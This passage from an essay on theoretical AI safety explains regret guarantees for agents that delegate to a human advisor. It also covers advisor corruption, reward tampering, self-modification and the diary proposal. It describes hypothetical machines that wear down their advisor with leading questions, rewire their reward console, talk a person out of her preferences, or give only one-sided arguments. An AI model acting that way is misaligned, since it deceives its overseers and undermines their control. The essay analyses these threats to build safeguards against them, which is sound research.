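A machine that only avoids catastrophe might still earn little reward. The 2025 paper left open whether a machine could also earn high reward in a single attempt, when its actions change which states it reaches and some changes are irreversible. The 2026 paper shows that it can in worlds with infinitely many states. Regret is now the total reward the mentor would earn minus the total the machine earns, when both start from the same state and each follows its own course. If the machine gets permanently stuck in a state with little reward while the mentor reaches one with high reward, the machine's regret is nearly all the reward the mentor earns.

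The proof turns an ordinary prediction method into a safe agent in three steps:

1. Start with a method that learns to predict the mentor's action when it hears the right answer every time. Let it hear the answer only at random moments. It makes more mistakes, but the increase is limited.
2. Add the rule of asking in unfamiliar situations. Each remaining mistake now does little damage, and the total damage approaches zero.
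3. Use the resulting agent, unchanged, in a world where its actions affect later states.

The last step works because the machine never sees payoffs, so its behaviour is the same whatever they stand for. Let ρ be a limit on the total damage that holds for every payoff function satisfying local generalization. Payoffs can be chosen to stand for the probability of moving into any particular set of states, so ρ also limits how far the machine's course can differ from the mentor's. The machine then loses at most about ρ at each step, or (*T* + 1)ρ in total. In the two-button world, the machine starts with no similar experience, so it asks, and a mentor who knows the buttons presses the right one.

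Leaving out constants and logarithms, the reward lost and the number of questions both grow like

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

If one number describes the situation, the machine asks its advisor on about 32,000 of a million steps, or 3%. With ten numbers, it asks on about 530,000, or 53%, and it would have to run for about 10⁴⁴ steps to bring that share down to 1%. The share rises because the machine has to ask in every part of a space that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

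Neither paper's main text reports any experiments, and Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It requires a great deal of computation and perfect measurements of distance. Reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is also a major unsolved problem in machine learning. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

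### Comparing the guarantees

| | Kosoy, 2019 | Plaut and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| States | Finitely many | Infinitely many, with a measure of distance |
| What the machine starts with | A finite list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor, one of them true, and the reward function | A learnable class of policies that includes the mentor's |
| The advisor or mentor | May act randomly, but never destroys long-term value and sometimes acts optimally | Follows a fixed policy without randomness, which may be poor or unsafe |
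| Is the reward visible? | Yes | No |
| How the machine generalizes | By Bayes' theorem over its hypotheses | From similar states |
| Standard of comparison | The best possible policy | The mentor |
| Reward lost over the horizon | *t*^(3/4) | *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)) |
| Number of questions | *t*^(1/4) | *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)) |
| Horizon | Fixed in advance | Fixed in advance, though a standard technique removes this |

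The standard of comparison matters most for a machine that is meant to surpass its teacher. If the gardener usually waters at noon but dusk would be better, Kosoy's machine can learn this as long as she sometimes waters at dusk, while the other machine only learns to water at noon. The other machine's guarantee also doesn't protect against a dangerous mentor, since a machine that copies her into a trap has zero regret.

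Plaut and colleagues object that Kosoy's method needs a Bayesian calculation that is feasible only under strong assumptions, and that a real agent never sees exactly the same state twice. Both criticisms are fair. They also write that Kosoy's regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states. This seems to be a mistake, because the number of states doesn't appear in the bound, although it may affect τ. The bound for each hypothesis grows with the number of hypotheses, roughly as *N*^(3/2).

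In its conclusion, the 2026 paper claims the first guarantee of vanishing average regret for *multichain* Markov decision processes, the general kind in which some states may be impossible to reach from others. That claim is too broad, because Kosoy's theorem already covers finite processes of this kind. The introduction limits the claim to infinite state spaces, which is consistent with the earlier work the paper discusses.

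### Safe eventually or safe from the start

All these guarantees leave some chance of disaster at any finite horizon. In 2019, Michael Cohen argued in *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* that it would be very hard to prove that any agent is safe for its entire lifetime. He had recently shown, under some assumptions, that a certain agent becomes benign in the limit with probability 1, and he wanted a stronger guarantee.

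He assumes for the sake of argument that the agent perfectly understands what counts as evidence about the values humanity would endorse on reflection. Such an agent could presumably learn almost any utility function, including a disastrous one, depending on what it observed. A long series of sensor faults might teach it a disastrous one, and however unlikely that is, the probability isn't zero. So no one could prove that the agent is certain to be safe throughout its life.

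A reader of *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* objected that the argument shows only that nobody has yet proved a stronger result. The reader expected that one could prove a familiar kind of bound, in which the agent has a calculable probability of being at most slightly suboptimal by a given time. Such a bound would at least give a date. But if it measured performance from whatever state the agent had reached, an agent in hell would still count as a success.

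Kosoy's answer was delegative reinforcement learning, whose regret bound counts everything the agent loses from the first step, including while it is still learning. If the expected regret is at most 0.03 and a trap would lose the agent all attainable reward, the probability of falling into the trap near the start is at most about 3%. Some risk remains, but Cohen is right that certainty is too much to ask. The bound is still more useful than a guarantee about the distant future, which an agent could meet even after destroying the greenhouse.

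The figure depends on the theorem's assumptions, including the assumption that the advisor knows how to avoid every trap. Kosoy suggests in the discussion of *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* that one could instead judge the advisor by her own beliefs about the world, as in the corollary to the earlier theorem.

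## When the advisor is corrupted or the agent's code is altered

A careful advisor may not stay careful. The greenhouse machine could wear the gardener down with leading questions until she agrees to anything. Someone could also sabotage the line between them or take her place at the keyboard. The machine would still receive answers, but they would no longer reflect what she wants. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy calls all such events *corruption*. According to the essay's main theorem, a patient machine with a sufficiently careful advisor does almost as well as one that knew everything, and under certain conditions this holds even when corruption is possible.

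The machine gains nothing directly by corrupting the gardener, because its reward doesn't depend on what she reports. But corrupting her is still dangerous, because the machine will learn from her afterwards. If she starts opening the weedkiller whenever it asks, it may conclude that she wants the plants dead.

### Events that a good policy can avoid

Once an event has happened, it counts as having happened in every later history. Kosoy calls an event *avoidable* if there is a policy for each horizon *t* such that, as *t* grows,

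- the policy's regret goes to zero;
- the probability that the event happens within the first *D*(*t*) steps goes to zero, where *D*(*t*) grows faster than *t*.

For example, *D*(*t*) could be *t* ln *t*, which is about 13.8 million steps for a horizon of a million. All later steps together carry only a millionth of the total weight, so what happens in them hardly matters.

The theorem requires corruption to be an avoidable event, and it requires the advisor to be extremely averse to it. Before any corruption, she must act as a β-rational advisor would in an imaginary world with a different reward:

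$$r^{C}(h)=\begin{cases}r(h)&\text{before corruption}\\[2pt]\text{the worst utility attainable from the moment of corruption}&\text{afterwards}\end{cases}$$

(The essay's formula gives one minus this worst utility, which conflicts with the explanation beside it and with the proof.) She acts as if a corrupted machine would do as much damage as it could. After corruption, she may do anything.

Suppose the greenhouse can earn 0.8 and the worst possible policy earns 0. An action that is certain to corrupt the gardener then has a loss of 0.8. With β = 100,000, she may take it at most *e*^(−80,000) times as often as her favourite action.

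The proof first replaces the real world with the imaginary one. There, the reward is constant after corruption, so bad advice can do no further harm, and the earlier proof shows that some policy π learns to do nearly as well as possible. The result carries over to the real world because

$$\mathrm{EU}^{\pi}_{\text{real}}\;\ge\;\mathrm{EU}^{\pi}_{\text{imaginary}}\;\approx\;\mathrm{EU}^{*}_{\text{imaginary}}\;\approx\;\mathrm{EU}^{*}_{\text{real}}$$

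The inequality holds because, after corruption, no policy can do worse than the worst policy. The last step holds because corruption is avoidable. If a policy that earns 0.8 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of corruption in the first 13.8 million steps, it still earns at least 0.999 × (0.8 − 0.000001), or about 0.799, in the imaginary world.

Kosoy calls the requirement on the advisor much too strong. By the time corruption occurs, the machine may know enough to detect it and carry on alone, and even a machine that has learned nothing can usually do better than the worst possible policy. For example, suppose the gardener can save fruit worth 0.01 of utility by moving a heater, but moving it has a 10% chance of cutting the cable to the machine. If the machine already knows how to grow tomatoes, a cut cable does little harm, so moving the heater is sensible. But under the definition, moving it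 has an expected loss of about 0.07, so she must almost never do it.

### The brick

A reader of the essay objected that the definition of an avoidable event is almost uninformative for events that do no lasting damage. In the reader's example, a brick hits the agent in the face on step 2. The agent could dodge but doesn't, and it loses little utility from the blow. If *D*(*t*) is always 1, the agent has avoided the brick for *D*(*t*) steps, so "hit by a brick before step 3" counts as avoidable even though it is certain to happen.

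This objection assumes *D* grows more slowly than *t*, but the definition requires it to grow faster, so *D* can't be constant. The proof relies on this requirement to make the weight of all the steps after *D*(*t*) vanish. The event is avoidable if some policy dodges it with little loss, and unavoidable if the agent can't dodge it, so the example doesn't weaken the theorem in either case.

We can infer little about what a given machine will do from the fact that an event is avoidable. The definition requires only that some good policy avoid the event, and the theorem's guarantee concerns utility, so a machine with vanishing regret may still let a brick hit it if the brick does no harm.

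A more practical drawback is that the definition excludes corruption at a fixed date. If the gardener will retire after ten million steps whatever the machine does, her replacement by a stranger doesn't count as avoidable, because *D*(*t*) eventually exceeds ten million. This is so even though the machine might have stopped needing her long before then.

### Measuring the advisor's reluctance

A follow-up from November 2017, *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL*, replaces the imaginary world with a quantity that depends only on the advisor's behaviour. (DIRL is short for delegative inverse reinforcement learning.) If her policy is α, one can define her *reluctance* to take action *a* as

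$$L_\alpha(h,a)=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{\max_b\alpha(b\mid h)}{\alpha(a\mid h)}$$

Her favourite action has a reluctance of zero, and an action she would never take has an infinite one. Strict β-rationality requires her reluctance to be at least as large as the true loss at every step. The new definition requires this only of the totals. For every policy π,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}e^{-n/t}L_\alpha(h_n,a_n)\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}e^{-n/t}L(h_n,a_n)\Big]-\delta_0(t)$$

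where *L* is the true loss and δ₀(*t*) goes to zero as the horizon grows. The sum of true losses on the right is exactly the regret of π. Any course of action that does badly must therefore include steps that the advisor is reluctant to take.

The definition covers total corruption. Suppose a thousand leading questions would make the gardener approve of anything, but she would never have started such questioning herself. Her reluctance to start is infinite, so the total is infinite too, and the definition does not limit what she does afterwards.

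It also covers partial corruption. Suppose that after some event, her reluctance may fall short of the true loss by up to δ at each step. The definition still holds if she was reluctant enough to let the event happen. If a single action causes the event, her reluctance to take it must exceed its true loss by about δ*t*, enough to pay for all the later errors. For *t* = 1,000,000 and β = 100,000:

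| Later error per step, δ | As a share of one step's reward | Extra reluctance needed | Resulting limit on how often she takes the action, relative to her favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | A tenth | 0.1 | *e*^(−10,000) |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | A ten-thousandth | 0.0001 | 0.000045 |
| 10⁻¹¹ | A hundred-thousandth | 0.00001 | 0.37 |

The limits in the last column apply when the action does no other harm. A gardener may therefore risk very slight corruption quite often, but she must almost never risk anything worse. For a fixed δ, her extra reluctance must grow in proportion to the horizon.

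The theorem has the same conclusion, and β must still grow faster than *t*^(2/3). The machine now averages its estimate of the advisor's reluctance over the remaining hypotheses, and delegates when this average is at or above the threshold for every action. Its regret bound gains only a term that vanishes as the horizon grows. The follow-up lists only the changes to the earlier proof, which are short and easy to check.

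Accidents remain a problem. The advisor always has at least one action with zero reluctance, so there must always be a way to avoid total corruption. If the cable has a 1% chance of failing whatever anyone does, the definition doesn't hold exactly, because that 1% doesn't shrink as the horizon grows. The same calculation would then allow up to about 0.01 of extra regret, which seems tolerable.

### When the reward itself can be corrupted

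A machine that sees its reward has more incentive to corrupt its feedback. If the gardener enters a score after each step, the machine could rewire her console to always show 1.

Kosoy extends the theorem about a merely sane advisor, who avoids disaster but may otherwise choose badly, to this case. The extension divides states into corrupt and uncorrupt ones. In every uncorrupt state, the advisor's actions must never lead to a corrupt state, and at least one nearly optimal action must be certain not to. The hypotheses may now disagree about the reward, but only in states that at least one of them classifies as corrupt. The algorithm replaces all corrupt states with a single state with reward 0 that the machine can't leave. Kosoy proves that the regret still shrinks like *t*^(−1/4).

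Suppose the machine earns 0.8 from honest work and holds two hypotheses with equal probability. Under the first, a rewired console is a legitimate source of reward, so rewiring is optimal and a sane gardener would do it at least 10% of the time. Under the second, the rewired console is corrupt and she would never touch it. Rewards from honest work can't distinguish the two. Whenever the machine follows the first hypothesis, it plans to rewire the console, finds that the plan might be unsafe, and delegates to the gardener. Each time she leaves the console alone, the first hypothesis loses at least a tenth of its weight relative to the second. With a horizon of a million steps and a discard threshold of *t*^(−1/4), or about 0.03, the machine discards the first hypothesis after she has left the console alone at most 33 times.

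According to MIRI, delegation guarantees, under certain assumptions, that nobody will ever tamper with the machine's reward or advice channel. "Ever" is too strong for a finite horizon, because the machine may discard the true hypothesis and stop checking its plans against it. With six hypotheses and the same threshold, the proof allows up to a 16% chance of this. MIRI also says, as a special case of the guarantee, that the machine's own advisor can't lead it into a corrupt state, but the formal model assumes this about the advisor.

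Real corruption is usually gradual, and no advisor avoids it perfectly. As a direction for better theorems, Kosoy proposes limiting how far the machine's behaviour may differ from the advisor's, just as a quantilizer limits how far it departs from its safe distribution. If each of the gardener's own choices carried a one-in-a-billion risk of corruption, and the machine never took any action more than 100 times as often as she would, its risk would be at most one in ten million per step, or 10% over a million steps.

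### Changes to the agent's code

In the standard model of an agent, nothing in the environment can alter the agent's program. In 2018, Kosoy proposed a way to represent such alterations within that model. Any event that destroys the agent or changes its source code counts as a move into a state that the agent can't leave. The reward in that state is the expected utility of the world as it continues without the original agent.

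Suppose the greenhouse machine earns 0.8 a step if it leaves its code alone. A patch that blanks the scoring module leads to a state worth 0, because the plants die. A patch that installs a faster planner with the same goal leads to a state worth 0.9. A realistic value function calculates these values by applying the original goal to what the altered machine would do, so the machine should install the faster planner and refuse the other patch.

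The machine can't learn these values by trial. To learn from its own experience what a patch does, it has to install the patch, which always changes the program that was running the test. If the patch was bad, the altered program may not act on the result. Observing other machines might help.

An advisor who knows which patches are dangerous can supply the missing knowledge. A harmful patch is a trap, so a sane gardener never installs it. The machine delegates the decision to her as long as any remaining hypothesis implies that she would never install the patch. It can learn from her refusals without anyone installing it.

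Useful patches needn't be lost. If the faster planner permanently raises the reward from 0.8 to 0.9, each step without it loses reward, so a sane gardener would have to install it with probability above ε. The machine will eventually have it, either because she installs it or because the machine learns that she might and installs it itself. But a gardener who refuses every patch on principle isn't sane by this definition, so the theorem doesn't apply to her. Useful patches would also be lost if the designers classified every code change as corruption, because the algorithm gives all corrupt states a reward of 0.

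The theorem about traps is proved for finite worlds, and it covers harmful patches if the hypotheses describe them as traps. Treating code changes as inescapable states is a modelling choice, and no theorem shows that it fits a real machine. To give the faster planner a value of 0.9, a hypothesis must predict how well a better planner will perform, which is the problem that work on trusting a successor was meant to solve. If an advisor makes the choice herself, she needs to know this instead.

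The representation ends at the first rewrite, so it doesn't cover a machine that expects to improve itself many times. For that case, Kosoy suggests a game in which every possible version of the agent is a player and the version currently running moves. All the versions could perhaps cooperate if any change to the utility function counted as a trap. A guarantee for such games would then also apply to repeated self-modification, but Kosoy had not proved such a guarantee.

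A machine can also be altered from the inside. If it simulates other agents while it reasons, one of them might exploit a bug in its software. Delegation doesn't address this, because no action of the machine causes the change. Kosoy proposes running the whole machine under *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A simulated agent would then find it very hard to affect the hardware in any useful way, but the calculations would be much slower. The alternative is a formal proof that nothing can break the software from within, but this would require an accurate model of the hardware and its surroundings.

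### A separate reward function for every state

Treating a person as either corrupt or uncorrupt doesn't fit someone whose wishes simply change. In 2019, Kosoy suggested giving the person a different reward function in every state, where *r*(*s*, *s*′) is how good she considers state *s*′ when she is in state *s*. This turns the decision problem into a game in which a separate player controls each state and tries to maximize rewards according to that state's reward function. The machine succeeds if it reaches a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

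In the greenhouse, suppose there are two states. The gardener either likes tomatoes and has them, or the machine has won her over to cacti and grows those. In each state, the machine can leave her as she is or talk her round to the other plant:

| | Rating of the tomato state | Rating of the cactus state |
|---|---|---|
| Gardener who likes tomatoes | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Gardener who likes cacti | 0.3 | 1 |

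With a discount factor of 0.9, the player for the cactus state gets 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 by leaving her alone. Talking her back into tomatoes would give it at most 1 + 0.9 × 10 × 0.3 = 3.7, if she then stayed with them. The player for the tomato state gets 8 by leaving her alone. If it talked her into cacti, she would stay with them, and it would get only 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 × 0.1 = 1.7. In equilibrium, the machine therefore never changes her mind.

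A machine that scored each state by the tomato lover's wishes in that state would instead persuade her to prefer cacti, because that would score 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 × 1 = 9.8, while leaving her alone would score 8.

Players in a game can get stuck in an equilibrium that all of them dislike, but Kosoy notes that this can't happen here if every state has the same reward function, because the equilibrium condition is then the ordinary equation for an optimal policy. If the machine is still learning, the natural standard is an approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing its choice, and ε takes the place of regret.

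The equilibrium doesn't favour the gardener's original preferences over the ones she was persuaded to adopt. If an accident makes her love cacti, the machine will preserve that preference, whereas a model with corrupt states could classify the change as damage. Preserving the new preference may be right if she has learned something, but wrong if someone has drugged her.

Learning the ratings is also hard. In Kosoy's simplest version, when the machine visits a state, it learns how the person in that state rates the states the machine has already visited. To learn that the tomato lover rates cacti only 0.1, the machine would have to turn her into a cactus lover and then back again, an experiment it should avoid. Kosoy mentions a version with an advisor who follows the reward function of the current state, which seems necessary here. The proposal is a sketch and has no theorem.

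### An advisor who cannot follow the plan

Every result about delegation so far assumes that the advisor chooses well when the AI hands over control. A reader of Kosoy's research agenda questioned this, because a person who acts sensibly in her own life may not do so in situations the AI has created. If the AI is halfway through building a nuclear reactor and she doesn't understand reactors, she can't be relied on to choose a safe next step.

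The objection shows that the definition of sanity makes a strong assumption, because it applies to every state, including ones the advisor would never reach by herself. Suppose the greenhouse machine has rerouted the pipes, pressurized a tank and opened three valves before it asks the gardener which valve to close. Even if she has never harmed the plants, she may now name the wrong valve and burst the tank.

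Kosoy agreed that this is a real problem and traced it to the advisor's internal state. A person's next action depends on her thoughts and on what she has seen and done. In theory, one can infer her likely thoughts from the record of past actions and observations, but in practice this takes far too much computation. So even if the machine had behaved exactly as the gardener would have, she couldn't take over, because she wouldn't know the reasoning behind its unfinished plan.

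Kosoy's remedy is for the advisor to keep a *diary*, which counts as part of the environment. She writes down her reasoning as fully as she can, and acts on a complicated plan only after she has explained it there. A machine that does only what she might do must then also explain its plans before acting on them, in terms she could have written herself. The gardener would find a page on the pipes and the tank before she had to choose a valve. The designers would have to assume that writing in the diary has no other effect on the world.

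The reader replied that this is essentially transparency, which people already wanted from AI systems. Kosoy accepted the comparison but thought it useful that transparency would follow from delegation and a mild assumption, without a separate technique. The advisor wouldn't build a reactor without first reading an explanation of reactors, so the machine wouldn't either. Kosoy proposes the same rule for self-modification. At first, the machine would only suggest changes to its code, each with a written explanation of why the change is safe and useful, and the advisor would decide whether to accept them.

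Another critic imagined a machine that maximizes paperclips and builds a complicated gadget. The advisor doesn't realize that the gadget is a self-replicating robot that will turn everything into paperclips. The critic also asked whether delegation is any safer than having a person review all the machine's actions. Kosoy replied that the present theory is more or less a way to reduce the number of reviews, but that one should imagine a very conservative reviewer who never does anything complicated that she doesn't understand. Her caution would stop the gadget, but it would also stop the machine from using any plan it couldn't explain to her, which may rule out much of what makes a very capable machine useful.

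The diary is also hard to use in practice, because the advisor has to be ready to take over at any step and no one can read an explanation many times a second. The designers could let her decide about blocks of steps instead, but a block of ten steps with three options each already allows 59,049 sequences of actions, and the regret bound would get exponentially worse as the blocks got longer.

Honest-looking explanations can also mislead. The machine may write only explanations that the gardener could have produced, which protects her from strange forms of manipulation. But it could still give her every argument for a plan that she might have thought of and none against it, so Kosoy considers the protection insufficient. In 2019, Kosoy proposed building a stronger assumption into the machine's prior, namely that a person chooses almost optimally after hearing a debate between two agents,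 at least one of which gives the best possible advice. A single machine could reason from this assumption without holding a real debate. No theorem supports either this proposal or the diary, and both depend on how well people judge arguments about things they don't yet understand.
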